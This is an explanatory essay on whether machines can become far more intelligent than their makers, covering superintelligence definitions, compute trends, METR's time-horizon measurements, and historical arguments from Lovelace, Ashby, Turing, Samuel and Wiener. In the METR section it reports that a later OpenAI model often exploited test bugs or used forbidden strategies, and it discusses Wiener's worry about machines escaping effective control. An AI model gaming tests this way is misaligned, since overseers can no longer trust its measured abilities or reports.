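# Can machine intelligence far exceed its makers, and what would limit it?

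## What would it mean for a machine to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people?

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms both individual people and large groups of experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about how far such a machine could surpass its makers.

Some people believe that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who design them, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On this view, human intelligence is not a special threshold, and the remaining limits on such machines will be what they can sense and physically do. Some supporters expect rapid progress because better machines could design still better ones, a process I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

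The opposing position is that the data and objectives people supply limit what a machine can do. On this view, a system that learns from human writing and is then trained towards targets that people set may recall more than any scholar and work faster than any office, but it has no source of abilities that its makers lack.

### How developers build a current model

Today's leading systems are language models, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function, in this case with billions of adjustable numbers. Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment the writer used. The penalty for each fragment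 is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave it, so the penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Developers call the network a base model after pretraining and before any training by reward.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. A model might write a hundred attempts at a programming problem; a test suite runs each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The score is the objective, meaning whatever score, reward or goal training pushes the system to raise. The test suite is a verifier, meaning anything that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game. The method works best where a verifier exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*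 (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. It notes that developers find the method harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Developers can also devote computing power to a model after training, while it is in use. The model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or produce many candidate answers and keep the best. The same model often does better with more computing power, so a complete description of its capability has to include how much it was given.

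### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is especially good at tasks that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster.

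"Orders of magnitude" has a clear meaning for speed. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an essay for the website Edge, put the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. But the figure is for individual components, and a machine that needed many more component steps for each thought than a brain does would lose some of this advantage.

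The number of workers can also be measured, but output does not grow in proportion to it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect: twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate effort and must coordinate. Growth models represent this by raising the amount of labour to a power no greater than one. If that power were one half (an illustrative value), a hundredfold workforce would yield ten times the progress.

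Differences in the quality of intelligence are hard to express as a ratio. One could measure them by how many people, working for how long, would match the machine, but there is no ratio if no number of people would suffice. One objection is that a person with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so people can already solve every problem a computer can, and superior quality is just superior speed. This seems right about computability but matters little in practice. People cannot do a calculation that would take them longer than the age of the universe, so it would be odd to describe a machine that can do it as merely a quick human.

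*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom never properly defines intelligence and moves between three different conceptions of it. The objection has some merit here, because someone may show that a machine would think a million times faster than people and then conclude something about the quality of its thinking. That step needs its own defence.

### A bar for superintelligence

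*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting protein structure, because each excels in a single domain.

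They also propose that a superintelligence should reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That is more than 100,000 person-years of expert work in about a year. The experts may use only the technology and culture of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, and the standard would keep moving out of reach.

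Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They did not adopt it, partly because people with good AI tools might keep contributing long after machines have overtaken unaided people, which would make the test far harder to meet.

The threshold of 100,000 person-years is useful because it measures the machine in units of human effort. Passing it would show that a system has beaten the group, but it wouldn't show by how much.

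### What digital minds gain from more computing

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that could help a machine approach this level of intelligence. All six grow as computers improve.

Two of these advantages concern speed. Models take in and put out information at high bandwidth, and current ones can read several books in seconds. If a person needs eight hours to read a book and a model needs three seconds, the model reads about 10,000 times faster, or four orders of magnitude. More hardware also speeds up internal processing, either by running sequential steps faster or by running more steps in parallel, although with diminishing returns. Another advantage is memory. A model's working memory can be far larger than ours, and current systems have memorised large parts of the internet.

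The remaining advantages arise because an AI system is a file. Its operators can move it to another computer, so it can outlast its hardware. They can also copy it without loss, including everything it has learned, whereas each human expert takes decades to raise and train. Copies can also share experience. When many identical copies work in parallel, each can compute how its own adjustable numbers should change based on the data it has processed. The system then averages those changes and applies them to every copy, so that each learns from what all of them did. People have to share what they learn through speech and writing, which carry less information. Sharing experience has a limit, however, because a record of someone else's actions does not always contain the causal information needed to learn how to act oneself.

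Brains may have some advantages over machines. They use analogue computation, which could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital computation. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by N. Lawrence that our narrow channels of communication help us by forcing us to form deep models of the world and compact abstractions, and that a machine with abundant bandwidth may never face that pressure. Genewein and colleagues think training on human data transfers at least some of our abstractions to machines, but they leave open whether it transfers enough.

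The growth of these advantages is usually measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 a year, larger investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. In principle, each copy of a system that can run today could then be replaced by more copies than there are people. They stress that each factor is uncertain, and growth in investment looks the hardest to sustain. Even without that growth, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year, which would take a job from $1 billion to just under $1,000 in a decade.

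These are real orders of magnitude, and engineers can measure them. But they are orders of magnitude of input.

### Why the scale matters

IQ, the familiar measure of human intelligence, cannot express "orders of magnitude more intelligent." It places people relative to the average of a population, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. "Ten times as much" has a meaning for length or money because both have a true zero and equal units. IQ lacks a true zero, as does temperature in Celsius, where a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10.

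The most ambitious attempt at a universal scale is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who drew the common features out of many informal definitions and turned them into an equation. In words, an agent's intelligence is its average success across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

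Here π is the agent. An environment μ is a world with its own rules and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore gets a weight of about one in a thousand, while a 20-bit program gives a weight of about one in a million.

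The score orders all possible agents on one continuum, and Genewein and colleagues borrow it for that purpose while saying that they do not apply it literally. It is less useful for measuring how many times more intelligent one agent is than another. Nobody can compute it, and Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, calls it only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is also incomputable. The score cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so does each reward. If people scored 0.2, no machine could score more than five times as high, whatever its abilities.

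The computer scientist Hector Zenil's definition of superintelligence also has a ceiling. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he described a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted, and nothing can be ten times better than flawless. Progress below that ceiling can still be measured in orders of magnitude by counting errors. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts errors to a tenth, and a rise to 99.9% does so again. Zenil's own test covers abstraction, working backwards from results to causes, and predicting short sequences. Newer language models did worse on it than their predecessors, though they do better on most popular tests, so the choice of measure can affect whether models appear to have improved as well as by how much. He suspects that developers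 tune them to tests built around human abilities.

Games give the clearest illustration. The Elo rating used in chess measures playing strength on a scale where a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. Ord points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

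| Lead in Elo points | Odds against the weaker player | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Suppose a chess program starts evenly matched with an opponent who never improves, and gains 400 Elo points every decade. Its progress is linear when measured in Elo points, but exponential when measured in odds of winning, which grow tenfold each decade. Its expected score for the same games rises by 41 percentage points in the first decade, 8 in the second, and less than one in the third, so progress appears to stall. Ord observes that papers nonetheless describe AI progress in chess as "only" linear. He doubts that anyone has shown one scale to be the natural one, or even that there is a fact about which scale is natural.

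Some ratios still have a definite meaning. Anyone can check odds of 100 to 1 at chess by counting games. But that ratio is specific to chess. In noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw, so no intelligence could build up such a lead.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure general AI progress in real units comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, and measures each task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

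*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, was 12 hours. The horizon therefore grew from 30 seconds to 12 hours in a few years, a factor of 1,440, or about three orders of magnitude.

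The last of these numbers is much less certain than the others. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test suite had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long they would take humans, and the model solved so many of them that too few unsolved tasks remained to set a firm upper limit on its ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a different problem with a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its measurement depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, because the model so often exploited bugs in the tests or used strategies that the tasks forbade.

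*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, was published in November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while judgment lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

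Critics say the tasks were never representative of real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: software can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports this criticism. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The 50% point on that work is therefore a few hours at most, well short of the 12 hours METR had estimated for a model released eight months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues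 from such data that the gap between benchmarks and practice is widening. Performance on real work is lower than the benchmark suggests, but it is also rising steeply, so Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far.

Ord compares the horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system fails at a constant rate for each hour of human work a task contains. If it completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time, its horizon is one hour. At 90% the horizon is 6.6 hours, at 99% it is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is 693 hours. At 100% it is infinite. If the horizon kept doubling without end, the system would therefore approach perfect reliability on tasks of the kind tested, whatever their length. That is not physically absurd, but the system could still have large gaps elsewhere. It might learn poorly from few examples, fail to go on learning after training, or lack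 creativity. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing. That difference would matter most to the AI researcher François Chollet, who takes intelligence to be capability per unit of input.

### Which senses can anyone measure?

We can measure how much faster a machine works than a person and count how many copies of it are running. Memory, cost and effective compute can also be measured, though estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on the task chosen for the comparison. Machines are already ahead of people by orders of magnitude on several of these measures, and supporters of the second position can accept this.

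Performance on a particular kind of task can also be compared by ratio if someone first chooses a unit, such as odds in a game, errors remaining, or human working time. Person-years of expert effort are probably the most useful unit for the larger claims, because they apply to many fields and DeepMind's bar already uses them. They are hard to use for the largest claims, though, because nobody can assemble 30,000 experts for ten years as a control group. Judgments at that scale would have to rely on extrapolation or on historical cases, such as a problem that a whole field had failed to solve.

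Neither general intelligence as a single quantity nor quality in Bostrom's sense has an accepted ratio scale. Calling one system "a thousand times more intelligent" than another therefore has no agreed meaning beyond saying that it is better across nearly everything, or that it does things no group of people can. The serious disagreement is about how much a system's abilities improve as measurable quantities, such as effective compute, increase. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

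## Can a machine do more than its designers put into it?

If a machine could only return what its makers had put into it, more computing power would not take it far beyond them. An early form of this objection appears in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Its role, she said, was to make available what we already know.

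In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out the argument that a machine can do no more than its designer can, because it can select only what the designer made it to select. Ashby found this plausible enough to need a careful answer, and he spent much of the 1950s giving one.

### Turing's replies

Alan Turing had already answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. One of his replies was that machines often surprised him, because he worked out hastily what they would do and made mistakes. This is a weak reply, since dice surprise people too, and Turing himself expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises.

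He thought the objection rested on a common mistake, the assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would achieve nothing. But someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and never find out whether White can force a win.

Turing also proposed that programmers write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, often knowing little about what was going on inside the pupil. This proposal goes further than the reply about surprise, because a pupil can learn from people and events its designer never encountered. It leaves open whether the pupil can surpass everyone who taught it.

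### Ashby's chess-player

Ashby took up that question in 1952, in *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* He asked whether a machine could outplay its designer, not just beat him, because a win alone would prove little. The machine might win because the designer was tired or unlucky, or because it examined thousands of moves while he examined ten. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already accepted that a chess machine might well defeat its programmer.

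If a machine wins by calculating faster, it is using an advantage that its designer knowingly built in. To remove that advantage, Ashby supposed that the machine and the designer look equally far ahead. Neither can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so each has to stop somewhere and judge the positions reached. Whichever judges those positions better will then play better.

If the designer of a chess machine gives it his own criteria, such as how much a queen is worth or how much a safe king matters, it will choose the moves he would choose. To outplay him, the machine must form better criteria itself, because he cannot supply criteria he does not have.

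Ashby's solution was variation followed by selection by results. The machine changes its criteria at random, plays games with the new ones, and keeps them if it wins more often. Most changes will be useless or harmful, but the designer only has to specify that successful criteria are kept, without knowing which ones will succeed.

Ashby connected this with the argument from design for the existence of God, which assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. According to the editor of a later collection of his papers, Ashby's answer was that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information. This seems right in principle, but we can't infer from it how good the machine would become or how long that would take.

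### Amplifying selection

In his 1956 paper Ashby treated all problem-solving as selection. Producing candidate answers is easy, he argued, because any random process will eventually produce the right one. A mathematician, unlike a random process, can reject the rest. For example, an equation of 13 symbols, with 50 possible symbols in each place, takes about 73 binary digits to write down. Ashby calculated that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as binary digits, spell out any such equation more than 100,000 times a second.

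A designer's power of selection is limited, but he can use it to choose something that will do further selecting. Ashby compared him to a stoker, who can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal because the coal supplies most of the power.

In another of his examples, a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates stones from soil. Choosing one of eight sieves is a 3-bit selection, because three yes-or-no answers pick one item out of eight. The sieve may then sort 10,000 pieces of soil and stone, which could take up to 10,000 bits of selection. The extra bits come from the sizes of the pieces.

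Ashby's telephone example is less convincing. A man who knows two plumbers chooses one, a 1-bit selection, and his secretary finds that name among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection. Ashby counted this as amplification. But the name identifies one of the 50,000 entries, so the man has passed on 15.6 bits. He acquired most of them earlier, when he found out who the plumbers were.

Ashby had already built a small selecting machine, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes of components and came to rest only when four needles were stable at their central positions. If a bystander upset the connections, the machine tried new settings from a random collection of about 300,000 combinations until the needles settled. Ashby had provided the collection without foreseeing which combination would work.

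Random trial could be too slow on harder problems. If a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possibilities each, there are 100^1,000 combinations, and no machine could test them all. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought many social and economic problems could be broken up at least partly in this way, though he admitted nobody had explored the question adequately.

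Picking one item out of N takes the information in at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers, or about 20 for a million items. Ashby (1961) stated the general limit in *What is an intelligent machine?*, that selection can be better than chance only if the selector receives and processes information. He thought that people could make machines as intelligent as they pleased, but that the intelligence of a machine or a person could never exceed its power to receive and process information.

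### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

His program looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 when captures were pending, and it scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and that its opponent would choose the move with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum:

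score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number that measures a feature of the position, and each w is the weight the program gives to that feature. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not give the program the correct weights, or even specify whether each feature was good or bad.

The program found the weights by comparing its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. It treated the deeper score as more reliable and adjusted the weights to bring the immediate score closer to it. It also dropped features that seemed to matter little and tried others from the list.

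For practice, the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during play, while Beta kept its weights fixed throughout each game. When Alpha proved better, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. In one series of tests, many features started with the wrong sign, so the program counted advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. It detected this after 13 or 14 games.

Samuel's result does not fully meet Ashby's conditions. His program could examine far more positions than he could, so it might have outplayed him through speed rather than judgement. The games between Alpha and Beta are better evidence, because both used the same method of looking ahead. Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six of the first 28 games in the second series, which suggests that the learned weights improved the program's judgement. But Samuel had written the list of features himself, and he found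 no satisfactory way for the program to invent new ones.

The program's play was also modest. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, it became famous for winning a game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. Nealey's tournament record did not support that description, and in a rematch he won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were playing each other for the world championship. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, acknowledged that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

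A single program that outplays its author refutes the claim that no machine can outdo its designer. Showing that machines can go far beyond the best people would take much stronger evidence.

### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can and do exceed some of their designers' limitations. He cited checkers programs that became clearly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. People who had played against them found originality in their tactics and in how they weighted different features.

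Wiener's main concern was that machines could act faster than people could understand them. We might eventually work out why a machine did something, but too late to prevent the damage. He suggested that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner realised he should have stopped it.

Samuel replied in the same journal, Science, four months later. In extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." Its apparent intentions, he argues, are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

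This is a surprising position for Samuel, whose program used a procedure he had put in to find weights he did not know. If "put in" includes everything that follows from a procedure, his statement is true of any program that follows its instructions, but it does not limit how well the program performs. If "put in" includes only what the programmer knew, Samuel's own experiments contradict the statement.

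Samuel was right about the source of the goal. His program always treated having more pieces than its opponent as an advantage. He had pointed out in his 1959 paper that reversing the sign of the term for this advantage would make the program learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Since the learning procedure never changed that sign, practice could never have led the program to adopt the opposite aim.

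But a machine can cause the harm Wiener described without a will of its own. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked for, but he asked for the wrong thing and noticed too late. Wiener was therefore right that a machine can outperform its designers and escape their effective control, even if Samuel was right that its aims came from them. Samuel did not come to share Wiener's concern. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he described Wiener's fears as largely unjustified.

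Samuel acknowledged that someone could reject his view by holding that people act as mechanically as machines do. Turing had made a similar point ten years earlier, when he asked how anyone could be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known general principles.

### The data-processing inequality

Lovelace's objection does contain something true, which a theorem of information theory makes precise. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data we have about it, and Z anything we compute from those data. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data-processing inequality holds:

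I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In other words, processing data cannot increase the amount of information they contain about the world. The proof is short. We can split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "once we know." I(X; Z | Y) is zero because Z adds no information about X once we know Y. I(X; Y | Z) cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

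Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A computer could analyse the report for a thousand years and still do no better than believe the witness, which would make it right 90% of the time. Two more independent, equally reliable witnesses would raise the total to 0.86 bits, and a majority vote would then be right 97% of the time.

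Random numbers don't help either, unless they have some connection with the coin. In Ashby's proposal, random variation gives a machine new things to try but no information about which will work. That information has to come from the results of trying them.

The theorem also shows when Lovelace's objection would hold. If everything a machine receives about the world has passed through its designer, the machine cannot hold more information about the world than the designer does. This limit no longer applies once the machine has another source, such as a camera, an opponent or a collection of documents that the designer has never read.

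### Strong play from a short program

Even with no outside source, a machine may be able to do things its designer cannot, because having information is different from being able to use it. Consider this procedure for playing a game:

1. If the game is over, return the result.
2. Otherwise, try every legal move and apply the same procedure to the position it leads to.
3. Choose the move that turns out best for the player whose turn it is.

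A programmer can write this procedure and the rules of noughts and crosses in about a page of code. The computer will then play perfectly, even if the programmer doesn't know which opening moves are good.

According to the data-processing inequality, the computer has gained no information. The rules already determine the best moves in every position, so anyone who has the rules has, in the theorem's sense, no uncertainty about those moves. The theorem treats all the consequences of the data as already known, and Turing thought people mistakenly made the same assumption about minds. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how much a machine can gain by working out those consequences.

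Time limits what this procedure can do. Given the rules of checkers, it would play perfectly if it could finish its calculation, but Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices a second. His program's learned weights partly got around this problem by condensing the lessons of many earlier searches into a score that the computer could calculate in 7.5 milliseconds. DeepMind's AlphaZero, given the rules of chess, later used far more computing to reach superhuman strength by playing against itself.

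Chess and checkers are unusual because people can give a machine the complete rules. A computer in a sealed room could discover a chess strategy that nobody knows, but it could not find out whether it was snowing outside. Many scientific questions fall between these cases. For example, the known laws of physics may already determine the boiling point of a compound that nobody has made, even if nobody can yet calculate it.

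For a language model, the theorem sets a different limit from Lovelace's. Pretraining gives the model information recorded by millions of writers, and its developers have read only a tiny fraction of that writing, so the model's knowledge isn't limited to what they know.

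## Does learning from human data hold a system at the human level?

People wrote nearly all the text that models learn from in pretraining, so Lovelace's limit might return in a broader form, with a model learning what humanity has written down and getting no further. Even within that limit, a system that matched the best specialist in every field would outdo any single person overall. It is harder to say whether such a system could do what no specialist can, or form a concept absent from all its sources.

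### The case for a limit

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes large models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, which lets people use what others have found out. She made the case with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in a 2025 article in Science, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. On their view, the models could still be important without discovering anything themselves, just as print transformed science.

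Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that new knowledge starts from a theory, which tells people what data to look for. In their example, the written record in 1900 included many failed attempts at powered flight and scholarly arguments that it was impossible. A system that fitted its beliefs to that record would have told the Wright brothers to give up. The brothers believed the problem could be solved, split it into lift, propulsion and steering, and gathered data that nobody else had. The example is good, but the same record also described birds and Otto Lilienthal's glider flights, so the conclusion it supported depended on how well one reasoned from it.

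*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives a more formal version of this argument. A language model's architecture, its vocabulary and the length of text it can take in define a family of possible functions. Training selects a function from that family but never enlarges the family, so some errors may be impossible to correct however much data the model sees. This is true, but a family with billions of adjustable numbers is very large, and a scientist's brain has a fixed architecture too. To establish a limit at the human level, one would have to show that no setting of those numbers represents the theory in question.

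Thomas's other argument is about causes. Suppose a body of text records that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. Perhaps the vitamin helps, perhaps healthy people are keener on vitamins, or perhaps wealth leads to both. All three explanations can produce the same records, but they imply different results if doctors gave the vitamin to everyone. No amount of passive observation can show which is right without further assumptions. The theorem is sound, but human writing also includes reports of trials in which somebody gave out the vitamin, and a reader can learn causes from those. The reader still can't learn the result of a trial that nobody ran, unless it follows from other things already known.

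Samadi and Schuppert (2025) take the strictest position, in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*. They argue that learning algorithms can only fill in between their training examples (interpolate) and can never go beyond them (extrapolate). If people supply the knowledge needed to go further, they say, the machine "can never surpass human expertise". If the machine extracts that knowledge from the data, there is no guarantee that the patterns it finds will hold outside the data.

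Turing's point about unseen consequences counts against the first half of this dilemma, and AlphaZero's chess is a counterexample to it. The second half is correct, but it applies equally to physicists, who also can't be certain that a law holds where nobody has checked. Samadi and Schuppert also concede that, with very many variables, whether a new case lies inside the range of the old ones becomes practically undecidable, so it is hard to say where their limit falls. Their argument works best for their own example, the intensive-care patient whose combination of failing organs has no close match in any hospital's records.

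One version of this view treats dependence on people as a strength. According to Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and those values let them focus on what is relevant. Without such a guide, he argues, the number of possibilities to consider would overwhelm any computer. If he is right, language models get even their sense of which questions matter from people. That need not hold them at the human level, since students also get this sense from their teachers, and some go on to ask better questions than their teachers did.

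### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that models do more than imitate, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. A model has to anticipate all the writers whose text it is trained on, and often has to work out in advance what a writer simply looked up or observed.

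Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who picks 43 and 47 and writes "2,021 = 43 × 47" has done one multiplication. A model given "2,021 =" has to factorise the number to predict "43", which is harder. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factorise the product. Similarly, researchers can write the results section of a paper by running the experiment and reporting what happened, but predicting their numbers requires some knowledge of how the world works.

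The pretraining objective doesn't stop at the human level, because a model that already predicted text as well as any person could still reduce its penalty by predicting better. Yudkowsky was describing what training rewards, and he did not claim that training would produce it. No language model has learned to factorise enormous numbers by reading lists of them.

Whether the argument holds depends on what the text contains, because prediction rewards a model for learning the causes behind a text only where those causes have left a trace in it. On a long list of fair coin tosses, no predictor, however intelligent, can get its average loss below one bit per toss. In a table of daily temperatures, each day's weather depends partly on the day before, so a model that captures this dependence will predict better than one that doesn't.

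The reward for learning a law of nature from text may also be tiny. Tables of planetary positions reflect the law of gravity, but they make up a minute share of all writing. Predicting them perfectly would hardly improve a model's average score, so training only weakly favors learning the law.

Finally, a model may have an ability and not display it. If a game begins with several beginner's mistakes, the most likely continuation is more mistakes, so a perfect predictor would produce them. A model that understands the game better can therefore imitate a weak player more accurately without playing any better.

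### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the first controlled demonstration that a model can outperform everyone it learned from. From about a billion chess games that people played on Lichess in 2023, they trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models were small, with 50 million adjustable numbers, and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

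The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500, although the paper elsewhere gives the first a rating closer to 1,450. Lichess ratings work much like Elo ratings, so a player at 1,500 should score about 95% against one at 1,000.

The improvement appeared only when the researchers changed how the models chose their moves. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly a model favours the moves it considers more probable. The usual method raises each move's probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it originally gave that move. As the temperature falls towards zero, it picks the most probable move almost every time.

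Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes, with 10% making each. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the best move 40% of the time, just as the players do. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and the model finds it 73% of the time. Near zero, it finds it practically 100% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player it learned from. A model that copies the players' probabilities exactly performs at their average, which can't exceed the best player's level. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour the moves that the players collectively make most often, as in a vote. In the experiment, this raised the estimated chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players by only about two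 percentage points per position, from 37.8% to just under 40%. But the gain was concentrated in a few positions, where it was much larger, and these probably decided games.

The arithmetic of voting explains how weak players can produce a stronger one. If 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 make the same errors, the majority will be right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

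Real crowds fall in between. Suppose everybody holds the same mistaken belief on a quarter of all questions, and each judge is independently right 80% of the time on the rest. Each judge still scores 60% overall. The majority now scores 75%, however many more judges are added, because it gets nearly everything right except the questions on which everybody is wrong.

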